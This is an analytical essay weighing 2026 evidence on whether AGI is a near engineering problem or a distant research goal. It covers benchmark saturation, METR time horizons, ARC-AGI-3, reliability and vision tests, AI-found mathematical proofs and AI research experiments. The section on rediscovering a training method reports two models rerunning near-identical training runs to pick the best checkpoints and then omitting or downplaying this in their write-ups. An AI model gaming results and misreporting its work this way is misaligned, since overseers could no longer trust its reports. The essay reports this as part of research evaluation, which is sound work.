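Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, contains research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the tier saturated, meaning that leading models now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

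A rise from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months is remarkable, even allowing for the revision. But the test can now measure almost no further improvement. Even a model twice as good at mathematics could gain at most 2.4 points, which might be a single problem. Scores will therefore level off whether or not models keep improving.

Scores near the bottom of the scale have the same problem. A score of 5% doesn't show whether a model is close to solving many more of the problems or far from solving any others. People who took the low score of July 2025 as a sign that research mathematics was many years away misread it.

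METR has run into the same difficulty, and by February 2026 it described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). It could add longer tasks, but paying several professionals to spend a month on each one is expensive, so it increasingly relies on estimates and other evidence. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one test, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

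Once models saturate a test, researchers retire it and write a new one that models fail, so models look weak on current tests and strong on retired ones. Measures that place many tests or tasks on one scale, such as METR's and Epoch's, reduce this problem.

### Limits on data, computing power and money

All these trends depend on inputs that have grown very fast. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a run costs $1 billion today, at that rate it would cost about $80 billion in five years and more than $6 trillion in ten. Companies might be able to raise $80 billion, since OpenAI alone has announced plans for $1.4 trillion of computing. They could hardly raise $6 trillion for a single run, so the growth has to slow at some point unless AI makes the economy much larger. New data centres also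 need chips and electricity, which take years to supply on this scale.

Data is a different kind of limit. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage, but mainly where a program can score the results.

Scaling up reinforcement learning may also have given models a boost that developers can't repeat. Suppose reinforcement learning accounted for 1% of a model's training budget in 2024. A company could then use a hundred times as much while only doubling the total cost. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, another hundredfold increase would make the whole run about fifty times as expensive. On this argument, the short doubling times since 2024 should lengthen as reinforcement learning's share of the budget grows, unless new methods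 or cheaper chips compensate.

A slowdown in inputs might not delay the next few milestones by much. If Astra is two doublings away from tasks that take a working month, lengthening each doubling from four months to eight would delay that milestone by only eight months. Year-long tasks of about 2,000 hours are between five and six doublings away, so the same change would delay them by nearly two years.

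### From checkable tasks to messy ones

People who see artificial general intelligence as a distant research goal can accept nearly all the evidence so far, as can those who see it as a near engineering problem, because the first group mostly doubts that the gains will extend to work where nobody has defined success.

Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure some of this work in their update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the recent Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

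Companies' own records provide better evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on tasks its employees had given to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Success evidently depended a great deal on the kind of task, even within one company's research.

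A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, compared with about 40 hours for Astra on METR's tasks. The comparison is loose because the two organisations timed and scored their tasks differently, but a roughly fourteenfold gap is too large to ignore.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. Faisal puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from their scores on Epoch's index, so any error in that conversion would carry over to the ratios. Employees may also have set some tasks that nobody could have completed,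 an objection Naam discusses.

The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If horizons on real tasks double as fast as METR's, a fourteenfold gap is a delay of about 15 months (3.8 doublings at four months each), which holders of the engineering view could easily accept. If real tasks improve much more slowly, the delay gets longer every year, and the research view becomes much more plausible. Naam found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. That favours the research view, but four months is only about one doubling at METR's rate, and the mix of tasks may have changed as employees gave agents harder work.

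### Trends that would count against each view

Another year of steady growth on METR's checkable tasks would be weak evidence for the engineering view. If such growth has a probability of 0.95 on the engineering view and 0.8 on the research view, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise someone's confidence in the engineering view from 50% to 54%. A clear halt would be stronger evidence for the research view. Its probabilities would be 0.05 and 0.2, so it would lower confidence in the engineering view from 50% to 20%.

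OpenAI's 80% horizon on its employees' tasks would be a better test, if the company keeps publishing comparable data. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach about three hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months, and about an hour if it doubled every seven. A result above three hours would count against the research view, because it would show that progress on messy work was keeping up with the fast trend, while a result below one hour would count against the engineering view, especially if models were by then completing month-long tasks in METR's tests. Someone who started at even odds, and who gave the high result a probability of 0.5 on the engineering view and 0.1 on the research view, would be 83% confident in the engineering view after seeing it.

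If progress stopped because companies could no longer pay for larger training runs or find enough electricity, AGI might still be an engineering problem, though a slow and expensive one like fusion. Stronger evidence that a discovery is missing would be test scores that levelled off well below the maximum while computing power, data and spending kept growing.

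## The abilities said to be missing

People who doubt that the trends lead to AGI usually name particular abilities that models lack. Four come up repeatedly: learning from little experience, retaining what they learn after release, performing reliably, and understanding the visible and physical world. Models were weak at all four in 2025. Scores have risen a lot since then, most of all on games whose rules the player has to work out, but what a higher score means depends on how developers achieved it.

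When a model gains an ability it was said to lack, this supports the engineering view only if known methods were enough and the ability carries over to tasks the developers didn't train for. If the gain took a discovery, it shows only that discoveries can come quickly. The ability must carry over because many people who hold the research view already accept that laboratories can teach a model almost any task with a clear measure of success, so one more such task wouldn't surprise them.

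Suppose a model's score jumps after its developers train it on thousands of similar questions. Someone might give that result a probability of 0.9 on the engineering view and 0.8 on the research view, which would raise their confidence in the engineering view from 50% to only 53%. If the model's score jumped without practice on similar questions, and it also improved on unrelated tests, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.2, which would raise their confidence from 50% to 78%.

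### Learning from little experience

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to master something. Its best-known tests are Chollet's ARC puzzles. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 a puzzle. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified reached 37.6%. A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

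Much of that rise may come from practice. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and then train it on its correct solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this has happened, deliberately or not. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours as ARC puzzles do, although nobody had told it the colours or mentioned ARC.

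### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed the third version of its test to be harder to practise for. Each puzzle is a small turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. An easy opening level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers made the 110 hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

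Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. If a person finishes a level in *h* moves and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is roughly

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes 100 moves where a person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count.

The choice of whose result sets *h* matters near the top of the scale. The Decoder reported that, at launch, *h* came from the second-best of ten first-time players. The April version of the foundation's paper uses roughly the median player among those who finished the level. If the second-best player took 10 moves and the median player 14, an AI that took 14 would score 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The launch scores were close to zero under both rules.

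"Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," ARC Prize (2026) announced on 25 March. The human score means that at least two testers finished every game, not that a typical person does. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that all ten people who tried one game finished it, while only six of twelve finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

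| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

All scores except the marked one are for hidden games. The spring figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

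A little over five months after the test launched, a model solved it. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long. Neither setup gave the model strategies for these games. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

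Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different setups. In the standard setup, the score rose eightfold in less than two months, and better memory added another 37 points. With the memory features on and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its result with maximum effort in the standard setup. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fair way to compare different companies' models, which seems right. The setup with memory features is fairer for comparing a model with people, because people can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

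This evidence meets the carry-over condition better than most record scores. Astra had not seen the hidden games, and it used general software features that OpenAI also uses in its products. Scaffolds that people design for the games are much weaker evidence. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan, but they tested only on the public games and reran those that went badly. The foundation had earlier found that one such scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

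It's harder to say whether ordinary engineering closed the gap. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record are clearly engineering. OpenAI has credited Astra's other gains to a larger training run and to research, but nobody outside the company can tell how new the research was or whether training included many invented games. Someone who thinks AGI is a distant research goal could reasonably say that practice on such games explains much of the result. But few people who hold that view would have predicted in March that any amount of practice would be enough by September.

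Astra also had a head start from its training text. Researchers can remove that head start by training a small network on the puzzles alone. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest version, and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Without the head start, then, networks still learn much less from a few examples than people do.

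### Learning that lasts

The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% came from letting the model retain its own reasoning, so it is relevant to continual learning. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability in the 2025 ability audit. Developers can now supply such learning by keeping more of the past in the model's context, having the model write notes, or changing its weights after release.

OpenAI's July experiment shows how much the context matters. The test software had been discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI's staff changed two settings so that the software kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. The model's weights were unchanged, but its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,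 and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

But a context window fills up. If an office job produces 20,000 tokens of messages and documents a day, a window of 175,000 tokens would be full in under nine working days. After that, the model would retain earlier material only if the summaries kept it.

Written notes last longer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses a few moves at a time to test guesses about a game, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Nobody trained its weights on the test games. Running an open model on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component, which resembles business-as-usual work. Astra's notes were more inventive. It made up a compact notation for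 each game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and used it to plan long sequences of moves.

These agents learn within a game that people can usually finish in twenty minutes. Their notes may not still help after a year, when there would be thousands of pages and many would be out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests something closer to that by turning standard benchmarks into sequences with new subjects and expiring facts. Methods that store what they learn in the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but then did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use, which changes the weights, worked best when facts changed, though unreliable rewards easily misled it. The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability. If that's right, Khoja and Hiscott's estimate of one standard breakthrough may be too low.

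In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and its own graded answers, and let it reason about what to change instead of training it further. The model's edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, and over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rose. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves. Liu sees this as a step towards models that keep improving throughout their lifetimes.

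That could be the start of a breakthrough, but it isn't one yet. The model needed graded answers, which most work doesn't provide, and 6.6 points on one fairly small model is far from a year of learning on the job. Developers also have a practical reason not to change released weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains that safety reviews, test results and outside approvals all refer to one exact file, and an update invalidates them. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering that file, though one of the eight steps in its argument remains open.

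The 2026 methods have narrowed the practical gap, but they are not the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott called for. Better contexts and notes are ordinary engineering. They may be enough for many jobs, though Hendrycks and colleagues would class most of them as contortions.

### Reliability

A system can have an ability but not use it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. An original stayed in the test only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one model from the first half of 2026 got it wrong. Kelly and colleagues then gave 18 newer models six attempts at every question,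 without tools.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% on a stricter measure, the chance of getting a whole family right when the model answers each of its four questions four times. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The score for a family is the product of these chances over its four questions. One slip in one question gives C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 33% for that family.

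By that standard the best result, 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, is impressive. Its accuracy on a single try was 97.8%, so if its errors were random, it would have got all sixteen answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Instead, its errors clustered on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

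The description "easy for people" also needs qualifying. Individual testers, using pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models scored on a single try. At that rate, a person whose slips were random would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so their results can't show that people are more consistent than models. People and models did make different errors. People left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, or named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Models misread pictures, and in 8% of wrong answers they gave the solution to a familiar riddle, or accepted a false premise, without accounting for the detail that had changed. Marcus's account of unreliable generalisation would predict errors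 of this last kind.

Other results favour the engineering view. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its variants, which suggests that it usually had the ability but applied it unevenly. Newer versions also did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, while the September version of GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and its successor scored 92.4%. Gains that large between successive versions of a product look like the result of routine engineering. The models of 2025 can't be scored fairly, because the questions were chosen to defeat models only slightly newer.

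Consistency is also different from knowing when to say "I don't know". Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to label the wrong answers. According to its labels, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Models declined to commit to an answer in only 4% of the wrong responses.

OpenAI had the most consistent model, but its models gave the least warning of their errors. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so the figures can't show whether a model hedges more when it is wrong, as it must for its hedging to be useful. For an employer, accuracy and well-placed hedging matter more together than either does alone. An assistant that is right 95% of the time and flags the rest needs far less checking than one that is right 97% of the time and flags nothing.

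### Seeing and acting in the physical world

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, at 84%, and worst on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%. Models showed the reverse pattern, averaging 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on vision.

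More reasoning barely helps a model that has misread an image. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score for mathematics and rule-following dropped by 42 points, but its vision score dropped by only three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis from 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. It attributes 53% of them to misperceiving what was visible, 41% to misjudging what the scene implied, such as a hidden quantity or someone's intention, and only 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. This supports Khoja and Hiscott's claim that models reason well but see poorly.

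How poorly models do on vision tests depends on who chose the questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 items in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting items. The best score for reading text in images was 45.3%. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports much better results. Of 518 items that at least 85% of participants got right, all eleven strong models solved 261, and nine or more of the models failed only two. Failures shared by every model are better evidence of a missing ability than failures that vary from model to model, so counting looks like a real gap, while performance on much of everyday vision looks uneven.

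The best models are closing the gap quickly. On the strict measure for vision, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, while the score for Claude Fable rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between two versions. The developers couldn't have trained on most of these questions, because Google keeps them private. They may well have trained on similar questions, since embarrassing visual errors spread on social media and companies have good reason to fix them. The 2025 expectation that ordinary development would fix spatial vision has held up fairly well, though the companies haven't said what they changed.

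LeCun's objection concerns more than pictures, and none of these tests requires a machine to handle an object. ARC-AGI-3 does require prediction, but its grids don't change while the player thinks, and its rules never vary at random. A robot trained for millions of steps may still fail when the light changes or an object weighs less than predicted. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that adjusts to such mismatches while it plans. If robots turn out to need designs like that, the missing ability will have come from outside the language-model approach, as LeCun predicted. High scores on photographs are weak evidence either way, because a system can name every object on a table without being able to tell how firmly to grip a glass.

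## Whether AI can do original research

If some abilities still depend on undiscovered ideas, as LeCun expects for robots, AI may be able to find those ideas. A laboratory whose models could do original research would only need to run more copies of them for longer. Progress would then depend on computing power, which companies can plan and pay for. Proponents of the research view would be right that the remaining work is research, but wrong that nobody can schedule it.

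More attempts help only if somebody can pick out the successful one. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, independently of the others. A thousand attempts then have a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a program can check whether an answer is correct, the laboratory can keep the correct ones. But if people have to judge, and they accept 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, they will accept an average of 0.9 right answers and about 50 wrong ones. An accepted answer then has less than a 2% chance of being right. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using proof checkers such as Lean, and AI's strongest research results in the autumn of 2026 were in mathematics.

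### Four proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that singularities can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, running on an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, found the argument in 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

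If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have done about a century of continuous work in under four days. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's executives giving a consistent figure of "millions of dollars".

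OpenAI's staff acted much like the managers of a large research group. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without the fluid's internal friction) that nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. They used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. According to OpenAI, the agents came up with the mathematical ideas, but people made the important decision about where to concentrate the effort.

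The credit is in dispute. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had in fact solved the Euler problem with an outside force. Live Science reported Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of the unpublished work (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it, and says the proofs differ significantly. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. If Buckmaster is right, the agents got a promising direction from people and did less of the original work than OpenAI's account implies. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, also relying heavily on AI, released a proof that singularities can form with no outside force,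 as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

People and AI worked together more closely on the Riemann hypothesis. Proposed in 1859, it is the claim that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. A few months before the proof, Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a full proof. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only Lean code.

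According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says an important idea near the end came from Claude. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean community certified the proof within about a day. But the code runs to 17 million lines, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers.

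In the other two cases, AI seems to have supplied nearly all of the argument. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of the same products, and only the signs differ. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 quintillion of these products, yet a well-known shortcut gives the determinant in several thousand steps. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this, both with versions in Lean. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational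 complexity result of the year".

The invariant subspace problem is also decades old. When an object rotates, the line it turns around stays in place. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space with infinitely many directions, similarly maps some closed subspace, other than the trivial ones, into itself. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reported that an internal model had found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed it and that a formal version had passed proof checkers. Specialists can read and reuse five pages much more easily than 17 million lines of code.

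These four proofs are original research by any reasonable standard. Few people who hold the research view would have expected them in 2026, so those people should move a fair way towards the engineering view. But the proofs come from a handful of related models, which makes them much weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. People had also posed each question precisely long before and had accumulated many partial results, whereas anyone who wants to invent a method of continual learning must first decide what would count as one.

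A fifth mathematical project produced records but no new method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians can readily verify such a record, so a reliable check doesn't by itself lead to new ideas. But the searchers had little need for a new technique, because the old one was still producing records.

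### Rediscovering a training method

AI research is a more direct test of whether models could supply the ideas still needed for AGI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an experiment by Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) and no internet access.

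Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's improvement, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method is no better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory that used these models would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time they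 saved.

The experiment is weaker evidence that AI can't do original research than the scores suggest, for three reasons. Epoch chose SDPO because it had succeeded. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it too. And Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention in the study described below, so the underlying model might have done better.

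The third reason is that the test measured skill at careful experimental work at least as much as originality. When Epoch later gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, the model still couldn't match the published result. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it also fell short. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. A model that can't make SDPO work from a description would have failed the test even if it had thought of the idea itself.

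### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of how to grade research that has no score. Benchmarks don't have this problem because they give agents a number to improve. Other teams have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, and in 2025 one such paper passed review for a workshop and another for a major conference. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

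Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call shadow evaluations. They took two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public, gave an agent the main question of each, and had at least one of the original authors grade the agent's paper. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when new tables of data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The answers weren't online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

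The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, a computing budget for experiments and full access to the web. They completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

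The failures came after the first ideas had gone wrong:

- **Judgement.** The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and then drew sweeping conclusions. One tried a few signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could exist.
- **Creativity.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims without redesigning it.
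- **Backtracking.** They repaired details but never started again. The agent working on data tables rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and kept to its conclusion for the rest of the run.
- **Use of resources.** Each agent spent only about $1,200 of its $3,000. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Following instructions.** Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and the conference would have rejected them for that alone.

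A second trial of the data-table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, ran into many of the same problems. Sol managed its budget differently but no better, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. If an agent had a 50% chance of writing an acceptable paper, two papers would both be rejected a quarter of the time. The very low scores and the similar failures in every run are more informative. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They published the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. The agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have led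 them to write weak negative papers.

### How much faster AI makes research

AI could speed up research without doing a whole project alone. Evidence on whether it does so conflicts, even within one company. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Argon's model card lists both of Google DeepMind's warning levels for AI research as not reached.

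Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. His claim and the October report could both be true. If each advance takes 30% more work than the last, and AI makes researchers 30% faster, progress continues at the old rate, but it would have slowed without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains made since October. His remark is weaker evidence than the October report, because executives like to announce that progress is speeding up, while the report's findings were less flattering and included figures.

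METR's estimate for Anthropic, by contrast, is a rough doubling of the pace. This estimate was the main reason Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project shortened their forecasts. METR based it on judgement after seeing a great deal of internal information, not on an experiment. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

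Forecasts depend heavily on where the speedup falls within the estimated range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI researchers had four years of work left at the old pace, it would take them about 37 months at 1.3 times the speed, 24 months at twice the speed, and 16 months at three times the speed. It would take less time if AI's help also grew along the way. Forecasters who start from the middle of the range and add further growth will get early dates, and any error in the starting figure will affect those dates.

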